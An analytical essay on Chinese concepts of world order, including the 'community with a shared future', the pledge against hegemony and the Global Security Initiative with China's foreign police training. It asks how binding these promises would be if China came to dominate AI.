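# Chinese concepts of world order and the prospect of an AI-dominant China

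## What is being asked, and what counts as evidence?

Chinese concepts of world order are the ideas China's leaders and scholars use to describe how states ought to live together. Some are official doctrine. Xi Jinping, the head of the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, calls the order he wants "a community with a shared future for mankind", and he has added detail to it through four global initiatives, on development, security, civilisation and governance. Scholars have drawn other concepts from ancient texts. *Tianxia*, "all under heaven", is an old term for the world as one political whole, and "humane authority" is leadership that others follow because it is trustworthy and consistent.

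A world order is the set of rules and institutions through which states deal with one another, and the distribution of power that keeps those rules in force. The present order formed around American power after 1945. Scholars have long disputed whether a stronger China would work within it or replace it. Lim and Ikenberry, in *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*, describe one camp that thinks the order is "easy to join and hard to overturn" and another that speculates about an order centred on China.

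AI matters here because a large enough lead in it could change who writes the rules. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", a line that Hass, in *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*, considers fully consistent with Chinese diplomacy. If China did come to dominate AI, how would its leaders justify that position, and would they keep the promises they make today? Nobody has seen an AI-dominant China, so any answer is partly conjecture, and it is important to distinguish the conjecture from what the evidence supports.

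### Two meanings of hegemony

In Western scholarship, hegemony means one state's leadership of an international order. World Politics Review's *Hegemony Might Not Be All It's Cracked Up to Be* defines it as the ability to shape the international system through overwhelming power, whether benevolently, such as by founding institutions that others use, or coercively. Some scholars have used the term approvingly to describe the United States.

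The Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, is pejorative. Nordin (2014) points out in *Hegemony in Chinese?* that its first character, *ba*, also appears in the words for taking over by force and for despotic conduct. According to Small Wars Journal, an outlet on military affairs, the Chinese Communist Party judges hegemony by the type of power a state uses rather than how much it has. Mao could therefore accuse both the United States and the communist Soviet Union of hegemony.

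China finances roads, ports and railways abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative, and it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender that other states have joined. *What Is Hegemony?* (McKinney, 2018) likens both to the institutions that the United States set up after the Second World War, which it classes as a mild form of hegemony. Founding such a bank therefore counts as seeking hegemony in the Western sense, but not in the Chinese official sense, because other governments joined by agreement. An American admiral and a Chinese foreign minister can disagree about whether China is seeking hegemony here even when both have the facts right.

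The dispute goes beyond translation. McKinney borrows the historian Paul Schroeder's idea that hegemony and empire differ by degree, like warm, hot and boiling, and he puts China's conduct in the South China Sea nearer to hot. Consent can also turn into pressure. Hass argues that the more countries depend on China for their development, the more leverage Beijing has to demand political concessions. And a government that counts only immoral domination as hegemony gives up very little by promising never to seek it, because few states ever see themselves as immoral, as Cunningham-Cross and Callahan remark in a passage that Nordin quotes.

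Hass's account of Beijing's position relies on both senses of "hegemony". Chinese officials want to end "hegemonic politics", by which they mean strong states bullying weak ones. They are also content to build up power patiently until other countries recognise China as the leader of a new political order, an aim a Western scholar would call hegemony.

### What would it mean to dominate AI?

"Dominance" in AI is just as loose. Governments and companies are racing for supremacy, yet none of them has a clear vision of what winning looks like, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. At least three different things could go by the name:

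1. *Widest adoption.* More people, firms and governments use Chinese AI than anyone else's, whether or not it is the best.
2. *Most capable systems.* Chinese developers have the strongest models, and their rivals trail by some interval.
3. *Decisive strategic advantage.* China's lead is so large that it could impose its will on all rivals.

Wide adoption of a country's AI gives that country power over those who come to depend on it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the whole set of technologies that an AI service runs on. This power is limited when a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters. A ministry in Nairobi that has downloaded such a model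 can keep running it even if Beijing objects to Kenya's foreign policy, though it can't count on getting the next version.

Having the best AI models gives a state only limited power over others. The United States has them now, and it hasn't been able to dictate terms to China. Hass recounts that Washington retreated from its 2025 trade war under threat of losing access to Chinese rare earths and magnets. Only a decisive strategic advantage would let a state win every such dispute, and no state has one. China would give up little by treating all states as equals if its models merely had the most users, but a great deal if it could overrule everyone, so a pledge of equal treatment that looks credible in the first situation may not survive in the second.

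As of early December 2026, the strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind, though the size of the lag is disputed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that it may reach nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) put pressure on Chinese labs.

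The gap looks smaller in test scores than in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap shrank to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper and so not neutral, put it at around 3% in October. Both measures can be right, since two models a few points apart on a test may be most of a year apart in time, and neither shows a Chinese lead.

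China's more distinctive strength is breadth. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens in China. This breadth should help most with adoption, where price and availability can matter more than having the top-scoring model, provided that Chinese firms keep publishing their weights. Schaefer reports speculation that they will stop because frontier training is expensive and powerful open models are risky to release. However, Xi recommitted China to open-source AI in his July speech.

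### Whose words count?

The National Bureau of Asian Research (2020), an American research institute, argues that one has to study the Chinese leadership's vision from the "inside out" as well as watch what China does. This is a reason to read official texts, and it is stronger for a hypothetical such as an AI-dominant China, because there is no conduct to watch yet.

But plenty of people in China write about world order without speaking for the state, and foreign journalists mix them up. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) recalls a *Guardian* headline about taking Taiwan by force that rested on an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market paper. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, denies that anything in that paper is authoritative "in any meaningful sense". Her rule is that official comment has as much authority as its issuer has rank. For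 writing on world order and AI, the rule gives roughly this ladder:

| Source | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches, party documents, white papers | Xi's July 2026 speech; a Party Congress report | The official position |
| Ministry and security-service think tanks | China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | How analysts close to officials see the world |
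| University strategists | Yan Xuetong, on humane authority | Views within the permitted debate |
| Philosophers | Zhao Tingyang, on tianxia | Ideas that leaders might take up |

The Washington think tank CSIS calls the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, arguably the most authoritative document in China's political system. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, attributes this authority to how the report is written. A committee drafts it over a year, while party leaders and research teams submit several thousand recommendations, so the final wording expresses the leadership's collective position.

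White papers are also official, but the party's propaganda department oversees them. Parton (2022), in *China watching in the 'New Era'*, still finds them useful as guides to party thinking, or at least to "what the party wishes outsiders to think". He also advises comparing the Chinese and English versions of official publications, which differ more often than one might expect.

Statements linked to one ministry can belong to two levels of the ladder. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, has written in the Central Party School's newspaper that China's hard and soft power keep growing. CICIR, a think tank with ties to his ministry, has concluded that the liberal international order "has already collapsed". Hass cites both, and they are consistent with each other, but in the first a minister commits himself in a party newspaper. The second shows what officials are probably reading,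 which is not the same as what they have decided.

The most authoritative texts are often the least explicit. The Center for Strategic Translation discusses the official phrase "advancing towards the center of the world stage", which suggests global ambition but leaves the final aim unclear. Xinhua, the state news agency, was much blunter in a commentary on the 2017 Party Congress, where it wrote that China would "re-ascend to the top of the world". But the commentary has less authority than the official phrase, so it is weaker evidence of policy.

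### Set phrases and scholars' books

The vagueness is partly deliberate, because party leaders choose such phrases carefully. Officials repeat these fixed formulas, called *tifa* in Chinese, word for word. Qian Gang stresses in China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) that the party never uses them loosely.

In Wang's account, leaders and their drafting teams argue in private until they agree, then sum up the decision in a phrase that party media publish. Officials show their loyalty by repeating it exactly. If some stay silent or prefer a rival phrase, outsiders have a hint that the argument is still going on. A group formed in 1986 to plan political reform spent two days debating phrases before it settled on "building a socialist democracy", which then went into the next Party Congress report.

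The party can signal a new policy by changing a single word. In 2013 it changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". Wang treats this as a model case of a new tifa. Parton treats it as a warning, arguing that good Leninists never let go of the levers of economic power. I think the record supports both readings, since the leadership had settled on a new line, but that line was a poor guide to how much control it would give up.

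Counting words is a poor substitute for following a phrase through this system. Wang criticises analysts who noticed that "security" appears 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, against 54 times in the previous one, and inferred that security now outranked other policy areas. Counts also miss what officials say indirectly. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to research of this kind. When Chen Yixin complains of "a certain major power" that wrecks universal principles, his readers know he means the United States, but a search for that name would miss the reference.

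Scholars such as Zhao and Yan publish books under their own names without this institutional backing, and no official has to repeat what they write. Even a senior party figure can write without committing the party. Wang gives the example of Qu Qingshan, who ran the party's history research office but published an article on the "Chinese Dream" under his own name in a Beijing city paper, with no sign of institutional backing.

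Theorists' ideas do reach Chinese leaders, though. Air force theorists were writing about a "world-class air force" before Xi called for a "world-class military" in 2016, and Wang thinks it very likely that the second phrase grew out of the first. China Books Review's *Pax Sinica* (2026) describes policymakers already trying to put Chinese thinkers' ideas into practice, especially in the Global South. So a book by Zhao or Yan is good evidence of the arguments available to Chinese leaders, but it becomes evidence of policy only when the leaders adopt its argument.

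### Promises from a state that is not dominant

A reader who knows exactly what the official position is must still work out whether it reflects what China wants. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025) draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concludes that China is a status quo power with limited aims. *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"* (Gruffydd-Jones 2026) objects that such data show only what China says it wants.

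Kang and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that the party teaches its peaceful claims to schoolchildren, so it must at least want its own people to believe them. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay in their defence, adds that drilling a story into 1.4 billion people makes it politically harder to visibly contradict that story later. This argument has some weight, but the party also runs the schools and the evening news, and could use both to explain a change of line. Given what *baquan* means, the party might not need to change its line. Leaders who dominated other countries could sincerely go on denying hegemony in the same words.

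Closer reading won't solve the other problem, which is that a promise of restraint is only weak evidence of China's intentions. A promise helps to decide between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. While it was weaker than its main rival, a China that meant to share power would promise restraint, but so would one that meant to rule, because open threats would unite other states against it. Even a completely honest promise would not be enough to predict what China will want later. Legro (2007), in *What China Will Want*, argues that a rising power's intentions depend on how events bear out its leaders' doctrines, and that nobody can project them in a straight line from the present.

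China's conduct is better evidence, particularly where it already has the upper hand. Hass reports that in a 2026 dispute with Japan, China restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, applied military pressure and detained Japanese businesspeople. But Japan had a powerful ally, so China still had to consider the response, which it would not have to do if it had a decisive strategic advantage.

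## What does “a community with a shared future for mankind” commit China to?

Chinese leaders first used "community of common destiny", now the central phrase of their foreign policy, to talk about Taiwan. *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (Tobin 2018) traces it to Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, who applied it in 2007 to ties between the mainland and the island. Hu's report to the 2012 Party Congress used the phrase about Taiwan again and also extended it to "mankind", according to Chen's *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, an entry in a dictionary of party language. In Hu's modest version, a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others. Xi took the wider version to Moscow in March 2013, on his first foreign trip as president, and state media credit him with the global idea. The phrase's origin is awkward for a doctrine that now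 puts the equality of sovereign states first, because Beijing doesn't accept that Taiwan is a sovereign state.

Only the English translation has changed since then. *Mingyun* is closer to "destiny" than to "future", and official translators generally used "destiny" until the second half of 2015. Chen thinks they dropped it because it suggested inevitability, and because foreigners might take it as an expansionist promise of "co-prosperity", the word imperial Japan used for its wartime empire in Asia.

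Xi explained much of what the phrase means in a January 2017 speech at the UN's Geneva office, *Work Together to Build a Community of Shared Future for Mankind* (2017). He set five goals for the world: lasting peace, common security, common prosperity, openness between civilisations, and a clean environment. Few governments would oppose any of these. He was more specific about power, calling sovereign equality the most important norm between states, rejecting "dominance by just one or several countries", and saying that all countries should write international rules together.

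The party put the phrase into its own constitution that October, and China's legislature added it to the state constitution in March 2018. The *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) added to the preamble commitments to "a path of peaceful development" and to promoting the building of such a community. Neither addition forbids anything specific. The preamble's opposition to "imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism" was already in the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (1982), and it doesn't list what China itself will refrain from doing.

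Xi's ambitions for the phrase grew quickly. In June 2018 he told Chinese diplomats to "take an active part in leading" the reform of global governance. Tobin points out that Xi and his predecessors had previously called only for active participation.

### Two white papers and four initiatives

In September 2023, the State Council Information Office published a government white paper on the phrase, *A Global Community of Shared Future*. Most of the paper is about ideas. It describes "deficits" of peace, development, security and governance, and presents the world with a choice between Cold War blocs and cooperation. It denies that any "iron law" makes rising powers seek hegemony, and says the reform it proposes does not require dismantling the international system.

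The same office's second white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), released on 17 June, focuses more on institutions. In it, the government blames "a certain major power", the United States, for leaving international organisations, withholding money from them and paralysing the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. It proposes as a remedy the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2025 with five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. By Beijing's count, nearly 160 countries and international organisations support the initiative. In *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House sees Beijing balancing global ambition against financial restraint.

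China pursues the "community with a shared future" through four global initiatives, and the government presents each as an answer to a different problem. The development initiative addresses the gap between rich and poor countries, the security initiative addresses conflict, and the civilisation initiative responds to talk of clashing cultures and political systems. The governance initiative, the newest, is meant to stop the UN from weakening and to reform the institutions through which states would pursue the other three aims.

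Much of this is exhortation, but outsiders can check some of it:

- *Development.* China has set up a Global Development and South-South Cooperation Fund of $4 billion. In 2026 the government counted more than 1,800 projects and 80,000 trainees under the initiative, but the fund was no larger than in the 2023 white paper, which fits Chatham House's point about restraint.
- *Civilisation.* China promised in 2023 to invite 50,000 young Americans to exchange and study programmes within five years. It also got the UN General Assembly to make 10 June an International Day for Dialogue Among Civilizations, which cost it very little.
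- *Governance.* China has said it will not seek new "special and differential treatment" in current or future WTO negotiations. This is the leeway, such as longer deadlines and lighter obligations, that developing countries can ask for.

The WTO promise is the most useful evidence among these, because China gives something up and every other member can check whether it keeps its word. But the promise is narrow, since China has forgone only new privileges and has not renounced the ones it already has.

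### What kind of order is this?

In its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs defines sovereign equality as rights that every state holds regardless of size, strength or wealth. Others must respect each state's sovereignty and dignity and stay out of its domestic affairs. Each state may choose its own social system and path of development, and takes part in global decisions as an equal. The ministry puts the UN at the centre of global governance and says it does not wish to overturn the existing order or to "create another framework outside" it.

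Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng, international relations scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have described the order they think the four initiatives add up to. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published their essay, *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective*, in April 2026. Yan and Sun don't speak for the Chinese government, but their essay is blunter than the government's white papers.

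They write that Beijing wants a security order without military alliances, and above all without US dominance exercised through allies. It offers as a model its partnership with Russia, which it describes as aimed at no third country. The UN and regional bodies such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation would take over much of what alliances do now.

Beijing wants varying standards for judging whether a system of government is legitimate. It holds that universal values have never existed, so there is no common standard. On human rights, it argues that developing countries should put economic development before civil and political liberties, since people need food and shelter first. Yan and Sun see considerable overlap here with the views of many developing countries.

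Their economic section is the most conservative. China would like to return to the open trading order of the decades after the Cold War, from which it gained more than most countries. It opposes Western efforts to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, and it wants the G20 to require consensus before taking collective economic action, partly as a check on US financial power. But a consensus rule gives every member a veto, so if China ever held the position the United States holds now, a member such as Indonesia could block it.

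The political part is the most disputed. The government lists democracy and freedom among six "common values of humanity", with peace, development, equity and justice, but leaves each civilisation to decide what the words mean. In the 2023 white paper, it likens the Western approach to the sale of Coca-Cola, whose syrup is made in one country and which tastes the same everywhere. Chen objects that the government's approach puts individual rights below the interests of states. Tobin finds it contradictory for China to demand democracy between countries while a single party silences dissent at home.

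It is also hard to defend the official position without a common standard. In *Harmony versus hegemony* (2025), Michael Dunford, a British academic who defends China's vision in the state magazine Beijing Review, proposes judging whether a country is democratic by whether its political order improves the lives of all its people. This is itself a universal test, based on results and not on elections. Kewalramani, in *China's Vision for World Order*, argues that such a test replaces accountability to institutions with material performance. He calls China a "selective revisionist" that would keep the UN, the World Bank and the WTO but change the values they stand for.

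The choice of test would matter a good deal in an AI-dominant China. If AI made the country much richer and its public services much better, its leaders could claim that it ranks first, although their doctrine holds that no such ranking exists. This is conjecture, but Yan and Sun already report that Beijing expects its proven success to attract followers.

### The pledge never to seek hegemony

In December 1972 Mao Zedong adapted advice once given to the first Ming emperor: dig deep tunnels, store grain everywhere and "never seek hegemony". Dunford traces the pledge that Chinese leaders still make to this slogan. In Geneva in 2017 Xi promised that, however strong its economy became, China would never seek "hegemony, expansion or sphere of influence". The 2023 white paper repeats the promise on hegemony and expansion but leaves out spheres of influence. This makes the promise harder to check,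 because it is much easier to tell whether a country has a sphere of influence than whether it is a hegemon.

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, gave the current wording of China's pledge on hegemony at a press conference on 8 March 2026: "China will never take the beaten path of seeking hegemony as its strength grows" (foreign ministry, *Wang Yi: Multipolarity is what the international landscape should look like*, 2026). He also rejected the idea that major countries can run the world. He cited the constitution only for peaceful development and an independent foreign policy, and based the promise about hegemony on what Chinese leaders have often declared.

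The 2026 white paper repeatedly condemns hegemony but omits China's promise never to seek it. The omission probably isn't a signal, though dropping a fixed phrase can be one. Wang had made the promise only three months earlier, and the paper is mainly about institutions.

Wang promised that China would show restraint "as its strength grows", so his pledge covers a much stronger China. Yan and Sun quote him approvingly but expect restraint for a different reason. They write that Beijing does not intend to replace Washington as global leader in the foreseeable future because the gap in material capabilities is too large. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would close that gap, so their reason would no longer apply.

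Chinese officials answer this worry in the 2023 white paper by claiming that China, though long among the world's most powerful countries, has no record of aggression against others. Yet China invaded Vietnam in 1979, in what Beijing calls a counterattack in self-defence. A government that describes its wars this way could fight almost any war and still say it had kept a promise never to commit aggression.

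### Which promises could bind a dominant China?

A promise restrains a state only if someone can tell when the state has broken it. Some of China's meet this condition, and a few of them bear directly on AI:

| Promise | What would clearly break it | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Big countries do not impose their will on small ones | Cutting off a country's AI services until it changes its foreign policy | The country itself, if it has another supplier |
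| No country monopolises the advantages of development, and none sets up technological blockades | Keeping the strongest models from other countries to preserve a lead | Other governments, by protest or retaliation |
| All countries write international rules | Setting the rules for AI alone and making others adopt them | UN members, by refusing the rules |
| China keeps to peaceful development | A war of conquest | The UN Security Council, where China has a veto |
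| Countries pursue win-win cooperation and harmony | Nothing in particular | Nobody |

The promise against monopolies and blockades would be the hardest for an AI-dominant China to keep. The government wrote it with American export controls in mind, but the text makes no exception for when China leads. Taken literally, it would require China to share its best systems, or at least their benefits, just when withholding them would give it the most power. China's recent conduct with other goods is not encouraging. Kewalramani cites export controls on rare earths in October 2025 and supply-chain rules in April 2026 that threaten countermeasures. He thinks Beijing wants to depend less on the world while making the world depend more on China.

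The promise to treat small countries as equals is also specific enough that China can be seen to break it, and Tobin thinks it has done so repeatedly. In September 2018 a British warship sailed near the Chinese-occupied Paracel Islands in the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry warned that this would harm relations, and the state-run China Daily told Britain to hold back if it wanted progress on a post-Brexit trade deal. Britain isn't a small country, but Tobin offers the episode as typical of how Beijing treats partners it accuses of violating "mutual trust". Beijing can always present such pressure as a response to another country's offence.

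Wang's call for an "equal and orderly multipolar world" may leave room for a dominant China, though the word "multipolar" suggests an even stricter commitment. A world in which one state could impose its will on all the others would have a single pole, so the word seems to rule out decisive strategic advantage for any state, including China. But Wang defined "equal" as a matter of membership: every nation, whatever its strength, can "find its place and play its role". A dominant China could say that about any order in which the other states kept their formal independence and their seats at the UN.

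Formal enforcement of all these commitments is weak. China can veto any Security Council action against itself, and its courts cannot strike down a foreign policy for breaching the constitution. Kewalramani reports an official count of more than 40 countries and regional organisations that have joined China in "community" arrangements, but these arrangements rest largely on action plans and joint statements. Tobin observes that Beijing prefers partnerships to alliances partly because partnerships carry no treaty obligations.

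International courts have not constrained China either. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing dismissed the ruling as "null and void". Six months later, Xi said in Geneva that "the relevance of law lies in its enforcement". China has since led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation, which began work in Hong Kong in October 2025 after 33 countries signed its founding convention. Mediators can help two sides reach a settlement if both want one, but they cannot impose a ruling.

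The remaining check on China is other governments' goodwill, which it wants and would lose if it broke its word too openly. That threat would restrain China somewhat if its lead consisted of *widest adoption*, since disappointed customers could switch to another country's AI. It would restrain China less if it had the *most capable systems*, because switching would mean accepting worse ones. If China had a decisive strategic advantage, the threat may not restrain it at all.

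Defenders of the doctrine can reply that founding principles are usually vague and often have no reliable enforcer. The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of all members, but it also gives five of them a veto. Governments still use the Charter's language to argue their cases, and Beijing can fairly say that it is asking others to follow rules they have already agreed to.

Sovereign equality has also been valuable to weak states. The UN had 51 members at its founding and has 193 now, and many of the newcomers are former colonies. For them, a rule against strong countries choosing weak countries' governments is worth having even when strong countries break it. Dunford adds that the world needs no hegemon and that domination of one country by another is itself an obstacle to peace. A government that agrees with him can quote China's pledge back at Beijing, even if it doubts that China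 means it.

This defence answers the complaint about vagueness, but the comparison with the Charter fails because the party decides what "a shared future" requires. No single state can settle the meaning of the Charter, which judges, diplomats and rival governments have argued over for eighty years. Other states can object to China's language. In 2020, India and five Western countries objected to "shared vision for a common future" in a UN declaration because it sounded like Chinese political phrasing. States that adopt China's phrase have much less say over what it means.

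Sovereign equality protects governments from outside interference but does little to protect citizens from their own government. Suppose that Laos, which has agreed with Beijing to build a bilateral "community", chose to run its courts and police on Chinese AI. By the doctrine's standards, China would not have interfered, because the Lao government had consented. Laotians who objected could cite the "people-centred approach", but it is a commitment to their well-being and gives them no right to refuse. An AI-dominant China could gain a great deal of influence this way without breaking any promise it has made.

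## What would the Global Security Initiative mean if China had the strongest AI?

China already has an official framework for helping other countries with policing, the Global Security Initiative (GSI). Xi proposed it in April 2022 in *Rising to Challenges and Building a Bright Future Through Cooperation* (Xi, 2022), a speech to the Boao Forum, an annual Asian conference. He called security the precondition for development, set out the initiative in one very long sentence, and did not mention AI. Foreign diplomats struggled to find out what he meant because their Chinese counterparts had only a vague idea themselves, according to *When the process matters more than the content*, from the EU's security think tank, EUISS.

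Ten months later, officials expanded Xi's sentence into the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). It asks all countries to make six commitments:

1. Pursue "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, which means security for every country, reached through dialogue and development.
2. Respect every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity.
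3. Keep to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter.
4. Take the legitimate security concerns of all countries seriously.
5. Settle disputes by talking, since war and sanctions are no fundamental solution.
6. Maintain security against both military threats and "non-traditional" ones, such as terrorism, climate change and cyberattacks.

The ministry also lists twenty priorities for cooperation, from UN peacekeeping to food supplies. The fifteenth is for states to manage the security risks of AI and other emerging technologies, and to agree on standards and norms through an international mechanism with broad participation. The ministry rejects an arms race in outer space and supports a legal agreement on arms control there, but it takes neither position on AI. A China with the strongest AI could therefore go on building more powerful systems, including military ones, without contradicting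 anything on this list.

### Where indivisible security comes from

The initiative's commitment on countries' security concerns rests on the principle of indivisible security, under which no state should strengthen its security at the expense of another's. Diplomats from both Cold War blocs developed the idea in Helsinki between 1972 and 1975. *A Letter from Moscow* (Graef and Kühn, 2022) recounts that the Soviet Union wanted the West to accept the division of Europe, while Western and neutral governments wanted human rights to apply in the Eastern bloc too. The rule against gaining security at others' expense was added at a 1992 summit, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

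The Helsinki agreements also give each state the right to choose its own alliances, and the two rules can conflict. Poland used that right when it joined NATO in 1999, but in Russia's view the alliance had grown stronger and left Russia less secure. Russia repeated this argument in the draft treaties it presented to the United States and NATO in December 2021. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, made it again in a letter published on 1 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

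PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, rejected the argument two days later in *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* (2022). It replied that choosing allies is part of sovereignty, so NATO's growth cannot by itself break the principle. It added that NATO voluntarily limited the forces it stationed in new member states, and that Russia's aggression pushed its neighbours to change their security policies. Graef and Kühn agree that Moscow wanted a veto over NATO's enlargement, but they think both sides quote selectively. The West stresses the freedom to choose allies, while Russia stresses the duty not to harm others' security and leaves out human rights and the ban on using force.

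China's version is closer to Russia's. The foreign ministry doesn't list allies among the things each country may choose for itself, and it condemns "bloc confrontation". It also promises attention only to security concerns that are "legitimate and reasonable", without explaining who decides which concerns qualify.

### The Ukraine objection

The Global Security Initiative puts great weight on sovereignty, which Russia clearly violated by invading Ukraine. But China abstained in March 2022 when 141 members of the UN General Assembly voted to demand that Russia withdraw. In the concept paper, the foreign ministry mentions "the Ukraine crisis" once, as an example of a regional "hotspot", and does not name an invader.

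The way the ministry ranks its commitments makes this harder to defend. The ministry calls respect for sovereignty "the basic premise" of the initiative but attention to security concerns only "an important principle", so sovereignty should take precedence if the two conflict.

Chinese officials reply that they respect Ukraine's sovereignty. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said this to European counterparts the day after the invasion began, but added that after five rounds of NATO expansion, Russia's security demands also deserved proper attention. Officials also argue that condemnation and sanctions would not end the war, and present China as a peacemaker. The foreign ministry published a twelve-point proposal for a ceasefire and peace talks on the war's first anniversary, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Global Security Initiative*.

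This argument has some merit, since a mediator needs both sides to keep talking to it. But Turkey voted for the General Assembly resolution and still hosted Russian and Ukrainian negotiators later that month. China's partnership with Russia probably explains its silence better than its hopes of mediating do. If so, Beijing relaxes its commitment to sovereignty when a close partner violates another country's sovereignty, and it is unlikely to be stricter with itself.

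### What China does under the initiative

Most of the initiative's daily work concerns police, so Ukraine is a poor guide to it. Chinese scholars often describe the GSI as the international version of Xi's 2014 "comprehensive national security concept", which gives priority to political security, above all the party's hold on power. CSIS's *Deep Comprehension of the Global Security Initiative* translates an essay in which researchers at a state-controlled think tank similarly link global security to China's own.

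To track what this means in practice, Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment study *A New World Cop on the Beat?*, used official announcements and press reports to count interactions between senior Chinese internal security officials and foreign counterparts. They found 321 interactions at 227 events from 2022 to 2025. In 2023, the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, had at least 40 such interactions, while the Chinese military conducted or hosted about 25 senior-level visits.

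The same team counted training courses for foreign police in Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in *China's Foreign Police Training*, and Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026), in *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, did the same for formal agreements. Together the three studies give a fair idea of the scale:

| Activity | Period | Number found | Countries | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
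| Bilateral meetings of senior security officials | mid-2022 to mid-2025 | 201 | 69 | Greitens and colleagues |
| Police and security agreements | 2006 to 2025 | at least 205 | at least 74 | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Training courses for foreign police | 2000 to 2025 | 863 | 138 | Greitens and colleagues |

Most of this is ordinary police work. The agreements deal most often with cross-border crime, drugs and terrorism. The United States is among the five countries that have signed the most agreements. Of the 863 courses, 246 offered general "capacity building" and 172 covered criminal investigation, and more than half of those 172 dealt with drugs.

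Another 53 courses, about 6%, dealt with public order and regime security. In the Central African Republic, China trained hundreds of members of the presidential guard in firearms, special operations and "tactical interrogation". Some courses in other categories also helped protect governments from their own people. Chinese paramilitaries taught sniper shooting and riot control to Cuba's Black Berets, a unit notorious for suppressing dissent. In 2024 Pakistani police took a counterterrorism course that covered China's "preventive" campaign in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained Uyghurs on a huge scale.

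The true numbers are probably higher. Greitens and colleagues could verify 12,024 trainees over 25 years and estimate just over 20,000, but Chinese officials claim far more. *黄海之滨再启新程 共塑全球公共安全* (2026), an article in the state legal affairs newspaper Legal Daily, put the total for the past year alone at over 3,000, in more than 150 courses. Officials may be exaggerating, or they may be hiding some of the training. An instructor at Xinjiang Police College has recommended confidentiality rules for such courses because hostile foreigners might "hype" sensitive topics. Greitens and colleagues concede that the courses' effects on policing in the recipient countries are largely unknown.

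It is also unclear how much of this China would have done without the GSI. Police training peaked in 2019, three years before Xi announced the initiative. Zhuang and colleagues find that only five new countries have signed bilateral agreements since then (Burundi, Greece, Hungary, Mexico and Rwanda), with no clear shift in the topics the agreements cover. Greitens and colleagues nevertheless argue that the initiative is more than a new label for existing policies, because China has also been building new institutions.

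Their best example is the Global Public Security Cooperation Forum in Lianyungang, a port city in eastern China. The public security ministry started it in 2015 to protect a railway corridor to Europe, let it lapse, then relaunched it as a global forum after Xi's speech. Over 2,100 people attended the 2024 meeting, about four times as many as attended China's main defence forum that year. The organisers are also developing a Global Public Security Index to rate countries on public safety, which would give China a say in what counts as a safe country.

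The forum is also a trade fair. Forty-five Chinese companies showed surveillance, forensic and policing technology there in 2024, and by 2026 it had more than a hundred exhibitors, according to Xinhua's *Conference spotlights unity in security governance to bolster global stability* (2026). One exhibitor showed an AI-powered drone that he said could lock on to stray animals, fugitives or unauthorised drones and catch them in a net.

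Surveillance systems are a much bigger business than drones with nets. Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese firms sell "safe city" platforms, which combine facial recognition, identity databases and data analysis so that police can monitor a city in real time. According to Greitens and colleagues, more than 80 countries had adopted such platforms before 2020. The companies also train the police who use their products, and this training is separate from the 863 courses.

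In September 2026 China founded an intergovernmental alliance against telecom and online fraud at the Lianyungang meeting. It has 46 founding countries and 34 observers, according to Xinhua's *China-initiated international alliance to combat telecom, cyber fraud established* (2026). The agency's Chinese-language report, *国际打击电信网络诈骗联盟成立* (李 and 朱, 2026), adds that Beijing started the alliance to put the GSI and the Global Governance Initiative into practice, which the English report does not mention. The alliance addresses a real problem. Legal Daily reports that Cambodia sent back more than 10,000 people involved in fraud and gambling in 2026, and that Chinese police worked with American and Emirati forces to shut down nine scam centres.

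### Who could balance the strongest state?

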